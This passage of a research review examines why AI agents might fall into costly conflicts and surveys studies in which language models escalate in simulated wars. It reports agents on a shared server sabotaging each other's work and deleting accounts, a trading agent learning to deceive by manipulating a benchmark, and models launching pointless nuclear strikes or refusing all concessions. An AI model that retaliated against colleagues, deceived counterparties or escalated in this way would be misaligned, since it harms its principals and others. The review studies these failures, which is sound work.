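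Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility isn't a separate cause. A war over an indivisible prize is already a lottery, but fighting causes losses that a peaceful lottery would avoid. With the original numbers, a peaceful lottery that A wins 60 per cent of the time is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, compared with 0.5 and 0.25 for fighting. The difficulty is getting the loser to accept the result, which is a commitment problem. Copies of Mythos 5 solved a problem of this kind when they held a performance contest between their languages and the losers conceded.

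Parties may also fail to agree because there are several good deals. Hammond and colleagues note that if a resource can be split in several reasonable ways, the parties may make incompatible demands. In the original example, B might propose dividing the prize according to strength, which gives A 0.6, while A might propose dividing the savings from peace equally, which gives A 0.625. Both principles are defensible, and both sides would prefer either deal to fighting. If neither gives way, they lose a combined 0.25 over a difference of 0.025.

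Powell doubts explanations that depend on several outcomes being possible, unless they include a theory of why the parties would end up with a bad one. For AI agents, separate training might be the reason. Two agents from different companies could each have learned a firm idea of what is fair without ever having to reconcile it with the other's.

### Would AI agents have fewer secrets?

In some ways, AI agents are better placed than people to share information safely. An agent could use cryptography to prove a claim or let the other side inspect its code. In the example with two kinds of A, suppose a strong A could prove its strength. B would offer 0.7 to an A with proof and 0.4 to an A without it, and neither would fight. Economists call this unravelling, because once the strongest disclose, B can infer that an A that stays silent is weaker. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule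 out this outcome, since it covers claims that the other side can't check.

However, all the savings from peace in this example go to B, whose average rises from 0.325 to 0.45. A strong A gets 0.7 whether it proves its strength or fights, so B would have to promise it something extra to make disclosure worthwhile, which raises the commitment problem again. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes the more general difficulty that a party can't credibly promise not to exploit information once it has it. The paper describes this as especially acute among AI agents, which can process and exploit information at scale.

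Experimental evidence suggests that disclosing information in a negotiation is risky. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested personal agents that bargained for a user against a scripted opponent. In cases where the agent reached a deal both with and without an added sentence disclosing information, the sentence lowered its share of the gains by about 0.3 on a normalized scale. Disclosure also made deals 11 to 18 percentage points less likely. The scripted opponent couldn't reciprocate, so the test shows the risk of one-sided disclosure but provides little evidence about mutual disclosure.

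Hammond and colleagues describe a possible solution, which Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton proposed in 2023. An agent would reveal its information only if guaranteed that this could not leave it worse off. Software might be able to give such guarantees more easily than people can, because a program could read both sides' secrets, work out a deal and then erase what it had read. Such a program would have helped Japan in 1904 if Russia had trusted it.

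Deception by AI agents could make deals harder to reach. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which a trading agent trained only to maximize profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, misleading others about the state of the market. They also suggest that larger models may be better at deceiving smaller ones. Better methods for reading a model's internal workings could expose lies, but detecting deception remains an open problem. Agents' speed could help them reach a deal, since they can exchange far more messages than people before anyone acts. But if the first to act wins, they may act without negotiating.

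Deception has a practical advantage over these remedies because a single agent can start immediately, whereas verified disclosure requires both sides to adopt compatible tools and trust them.

### Would their promises be more reliable?

Readable code could also make promises more believable. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each player could submit a program that reads the other player's program before it moves. One possible program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. If one player submits a program that always defects, the other program defects too, and each gets 1. Neither player can gain by changing its program, so cooperation is stable even in a single round with no court to enforce it. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium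 in 2004.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language-model agents wrote programs to play games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma and exchanged them before play. The agents wrote code that analysed their opponent's code and adapted to it, and a mixed population of cooperative, deceptive and payoff-maximizing agents converged to approximate program equilibria. Reaching an equilibrium doesn't guarantee cooperation, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

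The rule about identical programs is brittle, since one extra space in either program's code would make both defect. More flexible programs look for a proof of how the other will behave, and one of them defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs of the outcome between any two of eight such short programs. People wrote some of the proofs and an AI agent wrote the others, so machines can do at least part of this reasoning.

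Real agents are much harder to read. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers inside a neural network, and nobody can yet work out from those numbers what an agent will do in a new situation. Even ordinary code is hard to analyse reliably. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament where programs could read one another's source code, analysing it proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored it. In that paper's own game, players write their strategies in plain prose for a language model to interpret. These strategies are easier to understand, but the other side must still trust the model to follow them.

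In the case of shifting power, A's agent might sincerely promise to keep taking 0.34, and B might be able to confirm this from its code. But A's owner could replace the agent once A was strong. The promise has to bind the owner too if it is to reassure B, and readable code alone can't bind the owner.

AI could make power shift faster. A company or country that gained a large lead in AI might become much stronger within months, which is the kind of large, rapid shift that Powell's condition requires. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that secrets and commitment problems both create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superhuman AI, and that commitment problems are the greater danger. Faster cyberattacks could also increase the advantage of striking first.

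More credible promises would also have drawbacks, because binding commitments can make threats more effective too. Hammond and colleagues point out that ransomware works better if victims are sure that paying will get their data back.

Early commitments are a particular worry. In the original example, A could bind itself to reject anything below 0.74. If B learned of this in time, it would do best to give in, because 0.26 is slightly more than the 0.25 it gets from fighting. But B could equally bind itself to concede no more than 0.51, and A would then do best to give in. Each side therefore wants to commit first, which Daniel Kokotajlo called a commitment race in 2019. If both make these commitments before learning of the other's, they are certain to fight, even though they have no secrets about their strength and no power is shifting.

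People usually get out of such a position by backing down. But an automated commitment is convincing because nobody can intervene, so people are tempted to give up the option of backing down. Hammond and colleagues give the example of Dead Hand, a system the Soviet Union built to guarantee nuclear retaliation if its leaders were incapacitated. A human override doesn't always help. In 2003, the operators of an automated American missile defence system had a minute to stop it from firing at a British plane, but they trusted the system, and both people on board died. Agents that can revise their commitments would be safer in this respect, but their promises would be less convincing.

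### Would they agree on how to divide things?

Agents could make it easier to reach deals over prizes that are hard to divide. They could search through more possible deals than people can, including ones that combine several issues, and run a lottery that both sides can check. But an agent can offer only what its principal allows. If a user has told it to produce a backend in Rust and nothing else, it has nothing to trade.

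Tighter limits on agents can make deals less likely. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*, one set of added controls made a small model breach its duties to its user less often, but also cut the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 59 to 26 per cent. The user may have been better off without some of the lost deals. Still, a developer who wants agents to settle disputes has to give them some authority to make concessions.

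Similarity might help agents agree on what is fair. Two copies of one model probably favour the same principle, and each may reason that if it makes an aggressive demand, the other will too. Developers at different companies could agree in advance on a rule for their agents, such as dividing the savings equally, although each would prefer a rule that suited its own customers. Another proposal is the safe Pareto improvement, a change to how the agents play that leaves no principal worse off.

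Training could also make matters worse. Hammond and colleagues warn that an agent that has practised against too narrow a range of negotiators can become badly overconfident. It may expect every opponent to give in to a certain demand because its training partners always did.

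## How does a conflict feed on itself, and how could an agent recognize it from inside?

Failed bargaining can explain why a conflict starts, but even a small dispute can grow until the losses far exceed the value of the prize. Simple models of arms races, auctions and endurance contests show how this can happen even when both sides have a sensible reason for every move. An agent that checks only whether its next move makes sense may therefore never notice that the conflict as a whole is ruinous.

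### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. In his model, each side builds up its force in response to the other's, but cuts back because force is expensive. If *x* is A's force and *y* is B's, then

rate of change of *x* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

rate of change of *y* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

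Here *k* and *l* measure how strongly each side reacts to the other, *a* and *b* measure restraint, and *g* and *h* measure grievance, which is negative for a side that is content. Florida State University's *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* proves that the race settles if *ab* is greater than *kl* and runs away if *ab* is smaller.

To see why, suppose that both restraint terms are 1 and both reaction terms are 0.9. If A adds one unit of force, B eventually adds 0.9, and A then adds 0.9 times that, or 0.81. Each response is smaller than the last, so the race dies down. If the reaction terms are 1.1 instead, B adds 1.1, A then adds 1.21, and the responses keep growing. The table shows each side's force if both start at zero with a grievance of 1.

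| Time | Reaction 0.9 | Reaction 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 17.2 |
| 30 | 9.5 | 190.9 |

One race levels off at 10 and the other grows without limit, but at time 1 they look almost the same. An agent early in either race couldn't easily tell which it was in.

An arms race can also begin between sides that have no grievance. With reactions of 1.1 and a grievance of −1 on each side, both disarm if each starts with a force of 9, but both arm if each starts with 11. Richardson suspected that people often mistake this kind of defensiveness for aggression.

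Because the condition depends on the product of the reaction terms, one side can sometimes stop a race on its own. If B's reaction stays at 1.1 but A lowers its own to 0.5, the product is 0.55. With grievances of 1, A then settles at about 3.3 and B at about 4.7, so A has ended the race without disarming but is weaker than B.

Slow reactions can destabilize an arms race that would otherwise settle. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, study a version in which both sides act on outdated figures for the other's force and their own. By their formula, the race with reactions of 0.9 stops settling and swings ever more widely once the delay exceeds about 0.83 time units (50 minutes if the unit is an hour). Agents that check a shared system only occasionally might therefore overreact to a situation that has already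 changed.

The evidence for the model is thin. Richardson tested it on the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The growth fitted his equations very well, but he had only four data points. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) reports limited evidence of stable relationships of this kind in later military spending. Richardson called his equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think", which makes them more useful as a warning about automatic reactions than as a forecast.

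### The dollar auction

Stopping to think about the next move may not be enough. In a game that the economist Martin Shubik published in 1971, an auctioneer sells a dollar bill to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must pay too and gets nothing. Suppose two people bid against each other in steps of 5 cents. The trailing bidder then faces choices like these:

| Trailing bid | Leading bid | If the trailing bidder quits | If the trailing bidder raises and the other quits |
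|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | $0.25 | loses $0.20 | gains $0.70 |
| $0.50 | $0.55 | loses $0.50 | gains $0.40 |
| $0.95 | $1.00 | loses $0.95 | loses $0.05 |
| $1.95 | $2.00 | loses $1.95 | loses $1.05 |

In every row, winning with the next bid is 90 cents better than quitting. But once the bids reach 50 and 55 cents, the bidders together are paying more than a dollar for a dollar, and once the bids reach 95 cents and a dollar, neither bidder can make a profit. Shubik played the game at parties, and Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) quotes his report that total payments of three to five dollars were "not uncommon".

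The mistake is to ignore the chance that the other bidder will raise in response. Each raise costs the trailing bidder another 10 cents and pays off only if the leader then quits, so raising is worthwhile only if the leader is at least 10 per cent likely to quit. *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2017) describes an equilibrium in which whoever is behind quits with a probability of exactly 10 per cent, which makes raising and quitting equally good.

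Shubik expected rational play to bring in more than a dollar, but Ødegaard and Zheng prove that in equilibrium the auctioneer never takes in more than that on average. At that quitting rate, about 14 per cent of auctions that reach a second bid still end with a top bid above a dollar. Ødegaard and Zheng suggest that real bidders overspend partly because the game has many equilibria and the bidders fail to coordinate on one. In the best equilibrium for the bidders, someone bids 5 cents and everyone else lets them have the dollar.

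They also point out that planning to stop may not help. A bidder who plans to quit at 50 cents will find at that point that the 50 cents are gone either way, and that another 10 cents still buys a chance at a dollar. A limit is more reliable if someone else enforces it. For example, a developer could cap what an agent may spend on a dispute.

### The war of attrition

In some contests, the sides wear each other down instead of bidding. Suppose two agents want a prize worth 100, and each spends 5 an hour until one gives up. If the rival quits with probability *q* per hour, staying for a short time *t* costs 5*t* and wins the prize with probability *qt*, for an expected gain of 100*qt*. Staying is better than leaving if *q* is above 5/100 and worse if it is below. In an equilibrium where both keep fighting for a while, staying and leaving must be equally good, so each agent quits at a rate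 of 5 per cent an hour, which is the running cost divided by the prize. Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, derives the same result for any cost and prize.

This also explains why the expected gain is zero. An agent that leaves at the start gains nothing, so if staying is exactly as good as leaving, the expected gain from staying is zero too. When each agent quits at a rate of 5 per cent an hour, the contest lasts 10 hours on average, so each agent spends an average of 50 for an even chance of winning 100, and together they spend as much as the prize is worth. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) note that a contestant would do equally well by refusing to enter, although this changes if the contestants value the prize differently and each knows only its own valuation.

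The side that values the prize more may not even win it. In Levin's example, one player values the prize at 5 and the other at 10, yet the first wins two-thirds of the time. Each player has to quit at a rate that keeps the other indifferent between quitting and continuing, so the player with more at stake quits faster. Levin finds this strange and thinks it may be more realistic for the player with less at stake to drop out at once, which is also an equilibrium and wastes nothing.

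Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival will never quit, perhaps because its developer trained it to be stubborn. After 20 hours of fighting, the agent should put that chance at 27 per cent. In Levin's version of the model, every rival that was going to quit has done so by hour 46, so the agent has no reason to continue. It would have spent 230 by then, and it could have left at any earlier time without lowering its expected payoff.

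### Spiral or deterrence problem?

Leaving is not always safe, because the rival may respond by demanding more. In a 1976 book, the political scientist Robert Jervis described two kinds of conflict that call for opposite responses. In a spiral, each side punishes the other in the hope of better behaviour, but the punishment frightens or angers the other side into behaving worse. Concessions would calm this kind of conflict. In a deterrence problem, a concession convinces the other side that threats work, so it makes further demands that standing firm would have prevented.

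Suppose an agent finds that something has killed its program. It kills another agent's program in return, and that agent responds with a stronger attack. Either a frightened colleague or a saboteur would do this. If both are equally likely to hit back, the stronger attack doesn't help the agent tell which one it is facing, but the agent may still take it as proof of malice. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (2017) explains that states underestimate how aggressive they look, believe that circumstances forced them to act, and assume the other side knows this, so when the other side reacts with hostility, they think they did nothing to provoke it.

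Historians face the same ambiguity. Before 1914, the British officials Eyre Crowe and Thomas Sanderson disagreed in writing about Germany's intentions. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, argues that we still cannot be sure whether British policy followed the correct view. But in the 1930s, those who favoured concessions misread Hitler completely. Jervis also observes that when others do something unwelcome, leaders usually conclude that they misjudged the other side's motives rather than its situation. Anthropic's agents made the same mistake on the shared server.

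An agent can learn more about a rival by pausing than by counterattacking, because frightened and predatory rivals should respond differently to a pause. Suppose the agent first thinks the two are equally likely, and expects a frightened rival to stop eight times out of ten if left alone, but a predatory one only two times out of ten. If the rival stops, the probability that it was frightened rises from 50 to 80 per cent. The test can fail if a frightened rival doesn't notice the pause or a predatory one uses it to prepare.

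The MIT handout also describes concessions as more dangerous if the other side is strong, if it knows its claim is illegitimate, or if what it gains would help it take more. On a shared server, for example, giving up one file is safer than giving up administrative control. But an agent's rival may not think of itself as an aggressor, and then standing firm may be more dangerous than conceding.

Some conflict spirals involve no misunderstanding. Notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2018) distinguish spirals caused by misperception from those caused by real competition for security. For example, a first-strike advantage is dangerous even when each agent knows the other is well-intentioned.

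### Signs an agent could check

Based on these models, an agent could look for four signs that it is in a destructive conflict. Each sign can be absent from a destructive conflict or present in something harmless.

**Costs already above the prize.** An agent can't recover past costs, so they shouldn't in themselves affect its decision to continue, but they do show how often its rival has refused to quit. Suppose a bidder in the dollar auction starts by treating every probability that its rival will quit, from 0 to 100 per cent, as equally likely. After the rival has answered *n* raises, the estimated probability that it will quit at the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). After the ninth answer, when the bidder has spent about 90 cents, this falls below the 10 per cent needed to justify another raise. Stopping when costs reach the prize is therefore a reasonable rule for an agent that knows little about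 its rival.

This sign comes late, and it misses cases in which neither side has spent more than the prize is worth but the two together have, as with bids of 50 and 55 cents. An agent also may not know how much damage it has done to its own principal or what its rival has spent. The sign misleads when success is close. An agent that has spent 110 on a job worth 100 should still finish if that will cost only another 5.

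**One sign is that each side's moves only undo the other's.** An agent could check how much of its recent work consisted of restoring what others had changed, and how much of that work survived. On Anthropic's shared server, the agents kept overwriting the same backend, so a record of file changes would have shown this pattern. The pattern would not appear in an arms race or a dollar auction, where each side adds to its own effort and leaves the other's alone, or in a conflict where one agent locked the others out with its first move.

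A principal may also want an agent to undo another party's work. A security agent that repeatedly removes an intruder's software is doing its job and shouldn't stop just because the intruder keeps coming back. Agents can overwrite one another's work without being in conflict, as Anthropic's agents did when they all fixed the same bug.

An agent could look for rising force without progress by comparing what it is doing now with what it did an hour ago. If it has gone from restarting its program to deleting accounts, but is no closer to finishing, it may be in a conflict spiral. This check would miss a war of attrition, because that uses up resources at a constant rate. It would also miss the first stages of a runaway arms race, and a fight that one side wins before a trend appears.

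Force can also rise for reasons unrelated to the other side. Smith notes that military spending may grow just as fast because of pressures inside each country, or because both countries are responding to a third. Likewise, an agent may need more permissions and more drastic commands because its task is hard. Even when two agents are reacting to each other, force rises at first whether or not the race will later settle by itself.

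**The interference may have an innocent explanation.** Before treating lost work as sabotage, an agent could ask whether a colleague with different instructions, a scheduled clean-up or a software fault would have left the same traces. It could then look for evidence, such as who owns the program that made the change, or leave a message and wait for a reply. These checks take little effort and the agent can make them before it has harmed anyone, so it makes sense to do them first.

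However, this check would miss conflicts between parties who understand each other but can't trust each other's promises. A saboteur could also easily exploit it by posing as a colleague in an apologetic note, and an agent that always accepted such notes would lose its work. Even a true explanation doesn't settle whose instructions should prevail.

Looking for the signs together would prevent some of these errors. If an agent's changes keep disappearing, its methods are getting harsher and its task isn't advancing, a hard task is a less likely explanation than if only one of these were happening. But the combination would still miss a quick lockout or a slow war of attrition, and would still flag a security agent fighting a persistent intruder. It is therefore a better reason to pause and investigate than to surrender.

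### Would language models notice?

An agent could check for these signs only if it was willing to reconsider what it was doing. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) tested whether OpenAI's o4-mini model shows escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action because one has already invested in it. They adapted a classic experiment in which people choose which of two company divisions to fund, learn how it performed, and then divide more money between the two.

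When it decided alone, the model cut its losses. Of the $20 million it had to divide, it gave the division it had chosen earlier an average of $4.65 million if that division had done badly and $14.41 million if it had done well. It gave a failing division slightly less if it had chosen that division itself than if a predecessor had. As an adviser, it never supported an executive's plan to put more money into a failing division. This may reflect a general tendency to oppose spending after bad results, though, since it supported a plan to fund the other division only 12.6 per cent of the time.

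Discussion between two copies of the model gave worse results. The pairs escalated in 46.2 per cent of trials when one copy decided and the other advised, and in 99.2 per cent when they decided jointly as equals. This suggests that asking a second copy for its opinion may not be a good safeguard. But the paper's figures for the money these pairs allocated are inconsistent, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

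Barkett and colleagues also told the model to play an executive who had championed a failing division for more than 20 years, was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. It gave that division 69 per cent of the money on average. This is weaker evidence of a bias than it looks, because the executive also held stock options tied to the division and so had a personal reason to fund it. But it suggests that a model's willingness to abandon a losing course can depend on the role it is given. An agent told to act as a tireless defender of one company's interests might find it harder to stop.

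Other evidence points to a more general problem. According to *CogBias* (2026), Malberg and colleagues found in 2024 that language models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs, even when stopping had the higher expected value. Both results come from models much older than today's, and neither experiment involved an opponent who was also spending.

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, gave models a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided. When the doctor reported the colleague, the models attributed to the doctor less desire to harm the colleague than human readers did. This held for Gemma 4, a small model from Google, and for four Claude models, including Fable 5.1.

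Models might have detected malice without mentioning it. To test this, Wu and Shi trained simple classifiers to detect motives in Gemma's internal activity. They found little sign that Gemma had detected malice it didn't mention. In a similar story about an insurance employee, 8.5 to 16.3 per cent of people's written explanations mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass colleagues, compared with 0 to 1 per cent of Gemma's. Adding one sentence that gave the employee a grudge raised Gemma's figure to between 55 and 93 per cent.

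Different cues may explain why this result differs from Anthropic's experiment, where Claude agents were too quick to assume sabotage. The whistleblower was a sympathetic character who had done nothing to the models. The agents on the server had just lost their own work, which may have suggested hostility as strongly as the grudge did in the story. If so, models have no fixed tendency to trust or suspect others, and their inferences depend heavily on the cues they get. Researchers could test this by giving agents the same damaged files with different clues about the cause. The test would need to include some cases of real sabotage, because an agent that had merely learned to assume the best would do well in all the others.

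## Do language models escalate in simulated wars and arms races?

In simulated wars, language models often attack, and they rarely concede or accept peace once fighting has begun. But the results depend heavily on the rules and wording. The same model can hold back in one game and launch nuclear weapons in nearly every run of another.

### Who attacks first?

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a game to isolate the decision to start a war. In each round, two agents running on the same model choose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the outcomes for an agent, from best to worst, are attacking alone, peace, a simultaneous attack, and doing nothing while the other attacks.

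Games lasted at most ten rounds, but in the baseline version the agents didn't know that. The other versions added a third agent, revealed the number of rounds, or let the agents post public messages. Chupilkin ran each version 20 times with each of four models, for 320 games in all. The table shows the percentage that ended in war.

| | Baseline | Three agents | Known last round | Public messages |
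|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All four | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 |

The baseline gap between GPT-5 and Sonnet may partly come from an ambiguity in Chupilkin's prompt, which ranks the outcomes but doesn't specify whether the benefits of peace add up from round to round. If they do, and a round of peace is worth 3 and a lone attack 5, two peaceful rounds are worth more than an attack. If only the final outcome counts, attacking is better whatever the other agent does. The models' stated reasons match these two readings. GPT-5 wrote that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff", while Sonnet's reason for not attacking was that it would give up a continuing stream of second-best outcomes for a single best one.

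**A third agent** makes war more likely even if nobody behaves differently, because peace now requires all three agents to hold back instead of two. But the agents also became more aggressive, with about 62 per cent attacking, compared with 49 per cent in the baseline. GPT-5 reasoned that attacking would give it the best outcome if the others did nothing and would avoid the worst outcome if either of them attacked.

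A known last round removes the reason for restraint, as it does in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Gemini explicitly reasoned backwards from the tenth round and concluded that it should attack from the start. Every game Sonnet played ended in war, even though it never attacked in the baseline. War began in the first round in 60 of the 80 games, so knowing the end date brought attacks forward instead of delaying them until the end.

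**Public messages** reduced war, which Chupilkin attributes to signalling and reciprocity. Agents pledged restraint, and one GPT-5 agent proposed that anyone planning to attack should announce it a round ahead. But agents couldn't read messages until the round after they were sent, and most of the reduction came in the first round, when wars fell from 51 in the baseline to 33. After a peaceful first round, only one war broke out with messages and one without. Expecting to communicate therefore seems to have reduced war more than the messages themselves did, perhaps because it made agents expect a longer or friendlier game.

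The agents' stated reasons are weaker evidence than their choices. Chupilkin warns that the reasons are generated text, not direct evidence of what caused a decision. Peaceful games are also overrepresented in the counts, because a peaceful two-agent game produced 20 written reasons and one that ended in war in the first round produced only two. So about half the reasons in the baseline could favour cooperation even though 65 per cent of the games ended in war.

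A more basic limit is that the design can't test whether agents would exit a conflict, because the game ends at the first attack. It measures only restraint beforehand. We can't tell from Sonnet's perfect record in the baseline whether it would retaliate, negotiate or give way after an attack.

### Fourteen days of crisis

An influential earlier experiment did let agents de-escalate partway through. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight agents each run a nation for 14 simulated days. Each day, the agents chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack, and a language model described the consequences. In each simulation, the same model played all eight nations.

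*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that every model escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a simulation, and all were prone to arms races. The worst was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human ratings of its answers. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions outnumbered escalatory ones and violent or nuclear actions were rare. It also cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar results with 12 newer models.

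Rare outliers have a large effect on the escalation scores. A nuclear attack adds 60 points and a move such as opening peace talks subtracts 2, so cancelling one nuclear attack takes 30 such moves.

Elbaum and Panter tested whether users without technical skill could reduce escalation. They repeated the neutral scenario, which starts without an invasion or cyberattack, with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They ran each setting ten times. Some settings lowered the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, and others added about 50 words to a prompt of roughly 1,800.

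| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Add a summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Reflect on balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Reflect on ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Agents told to reflect wrote up to 250 words of private thoughts before acting. This reduced escalation far more than giving them facts about it. Reflecting on de-escalation cut violent actions by more than 80 per cent, and nuclear actions fell from about six across the ten simulations to none. Tension still grew over the two weeks, but the average score on the last day was 6.5 with the instruction to reflect on de-escalation and 11.1 without it.

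Both methods have drawbacks. A lower temperature makes a model pick its most likely choice more often. This helped with Mistral because its most extreme moves were mostly unlikely ones, but if a model's most likely choice is to attack, a lower temperature would make it attack more often. The de-escalation instruction works only if someone foresees a conflict, and the users in Anthropic's shared-server experiment didn't know there would be one. Elbaum and Panter also didn't measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so some may have lowered their scores by giving in.

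The paper concludes that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Results from one small model in one scenario are weak evidence for that conclusion, although they show that a user can change a model's behaviour with little effort.

Some of the escalation may come from the scenarios. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same crisis exercises as groups of university students, including disputes over Taiwan and the Arctic. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The models mostly justified their choices in terms of cooperation and stability, so such justifications are poor evidence that a model is acting peacefully.

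### How often do models back down?

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, both sides declared an intention and then chose one of 30 actions. The action didn't have to match the declared intention. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender.

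No model chose any of the eight options in about 650 decisions. The most conciliatory move any model made was to return all forces to their starting positions, which models chose 45 times (6.9 per cent). In all but one game, at least one side used nuclear weapons.

Models sometimes reduced the level of violence. After a nuclear alert, threat or strike, the opponent stepped down 25 per cent of the time. Payne reports that after a strike or something more extreme, the opponent did so 18 per cent of the time in the main analysis and 14 per cent in an appendix.

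An agent that recognizes a conflict spiral may still keep escalating if it believes stopping would be worse. In one game, Claude noticed that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated. In another, it wrote that it was in "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and then ordered a campaign of nuclear strikes, because it thought backing down would encourage rivals everywhere.

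Payne calls the lack of concessions "somewhat alarming". One suggested explanation is that training lets models learn to escalate but not to capitulate. Another is that they think any concession would ruin their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the rules and briefings gave a player who understood them little reason to concede. Each turn, territory went to the side that had escalated further, and a large enough lead won the game. A ceasefire would not have ended the game. The briefings also warned leaders against weakness. In one scenario, allies would defect if a leader backed down, and in another, the side that hesitated would face "total annihilation".

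GPT-5.2's games show that restraint could lead to defeat under these rules. In games without a deadline, it usually held back, and it lost all four it played against other models. Its opponents had learned that they could escalate safely. When it played a copy of itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. In games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won six out of eight. This resembles the effect of a known last round in Chupilkin's games, but Payne's games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios may have contributed.

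*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) tested fifteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, in 54 matches in which each side tried to destroy the other's base. Players could also propose a three-turn ceasefire, offer a peace that would end the match in a draw, or issue an ultimatum demanding surrender. They used diplomacy heavily but almost never reached an agreement, and only one match ended in peace.

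Again, the scoring made refusal sensible. A win earned 3 points, a draw 1 and a loss nothing, so a player that thought it had more than a one-in-three chance of winning did better to reject a draw. Surrendering to an ultimatum earned half a point, which was worth taking only if the player's chance of winning was below one in six. Together, the two sides earned 3 points from a decisive fight and 2 from peace. Payne's players, too, could gain territory only at each other's expense.

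Most of these wars were therefore not mutually destructive by the rules of the game. The models' refusals show that they pursue victory when the rules reward it, but not that they would keep fighting when every side would gain by stopping.

### The same models in different games

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to the only nuclear-armed side in a war between two fictional nations. Each model chose the last move of the war. In one version, its side was already certain to win, so a nuclear strike was pointless. With English prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched one in that version, while GPT-5.2 and three other models did every time. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about using nuclear weapons.

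*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) instead asked eight models what real countries should do in crises written by specialists. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers, although threats were more common. Touchent also tested three of these models. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 launched the pointless strike in 100 per cent of English runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 53 per cent. Neither result alone would let anyone predict the other, although the tests differ in more than their framing, because Touchent's prompt ruled out retaliation and told the model that its leaders expected it to win.

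Smaller changes also affect escalation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched the pointless strike in 40 per cent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026), eight models played out a dispute over Greenland, and all eight escalated more when the prompt raised the possibility of American coercion. Prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back almost to its usual level. Even when the wording stayed the same, a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of Jensen and colleagues' escalation prompts.

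A model's behaviour in crises is also a poor predictor of its behaviour in arms races. Gemini chose not to escalate in 58 per cent of its answers about crises, more often than any other model that Jensen and colleagues tested, but it rejected cooperation on arms control 69 per cent of the time.

The models may have seemed stubborn partly because they could only cooperate or refuse. In a small rerun, Jensen and colleagues let them propose something else. The models did so in 14 of 24 answers, each time offering to cooperate on certain conditions. An experiment that leaves out conditional offers can therefore make a model look less willing to settle than it is.

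### What carries over to ordinary work?

Wargame experiments can't show how often agents would get into conflicts in everyday work. In a wargame, a model may be acting out the hawkish leader described in its prompt, or it may recognize the situation as a test. An agent that books travel or writes software isn't leading a nuclear power, and its user seldom tells it to win at any cost.

Anthropic's shared-server experiment is closer to ordinary work, and Mythos 5 made peace in 98 per cent of its runs there. Its agents had less to gain from winning than the players in Ricci's game, because they were colleagues whose users could settle the matter later. That may explain much of the difference in how often the agents and the players made peace, although the models were also different.

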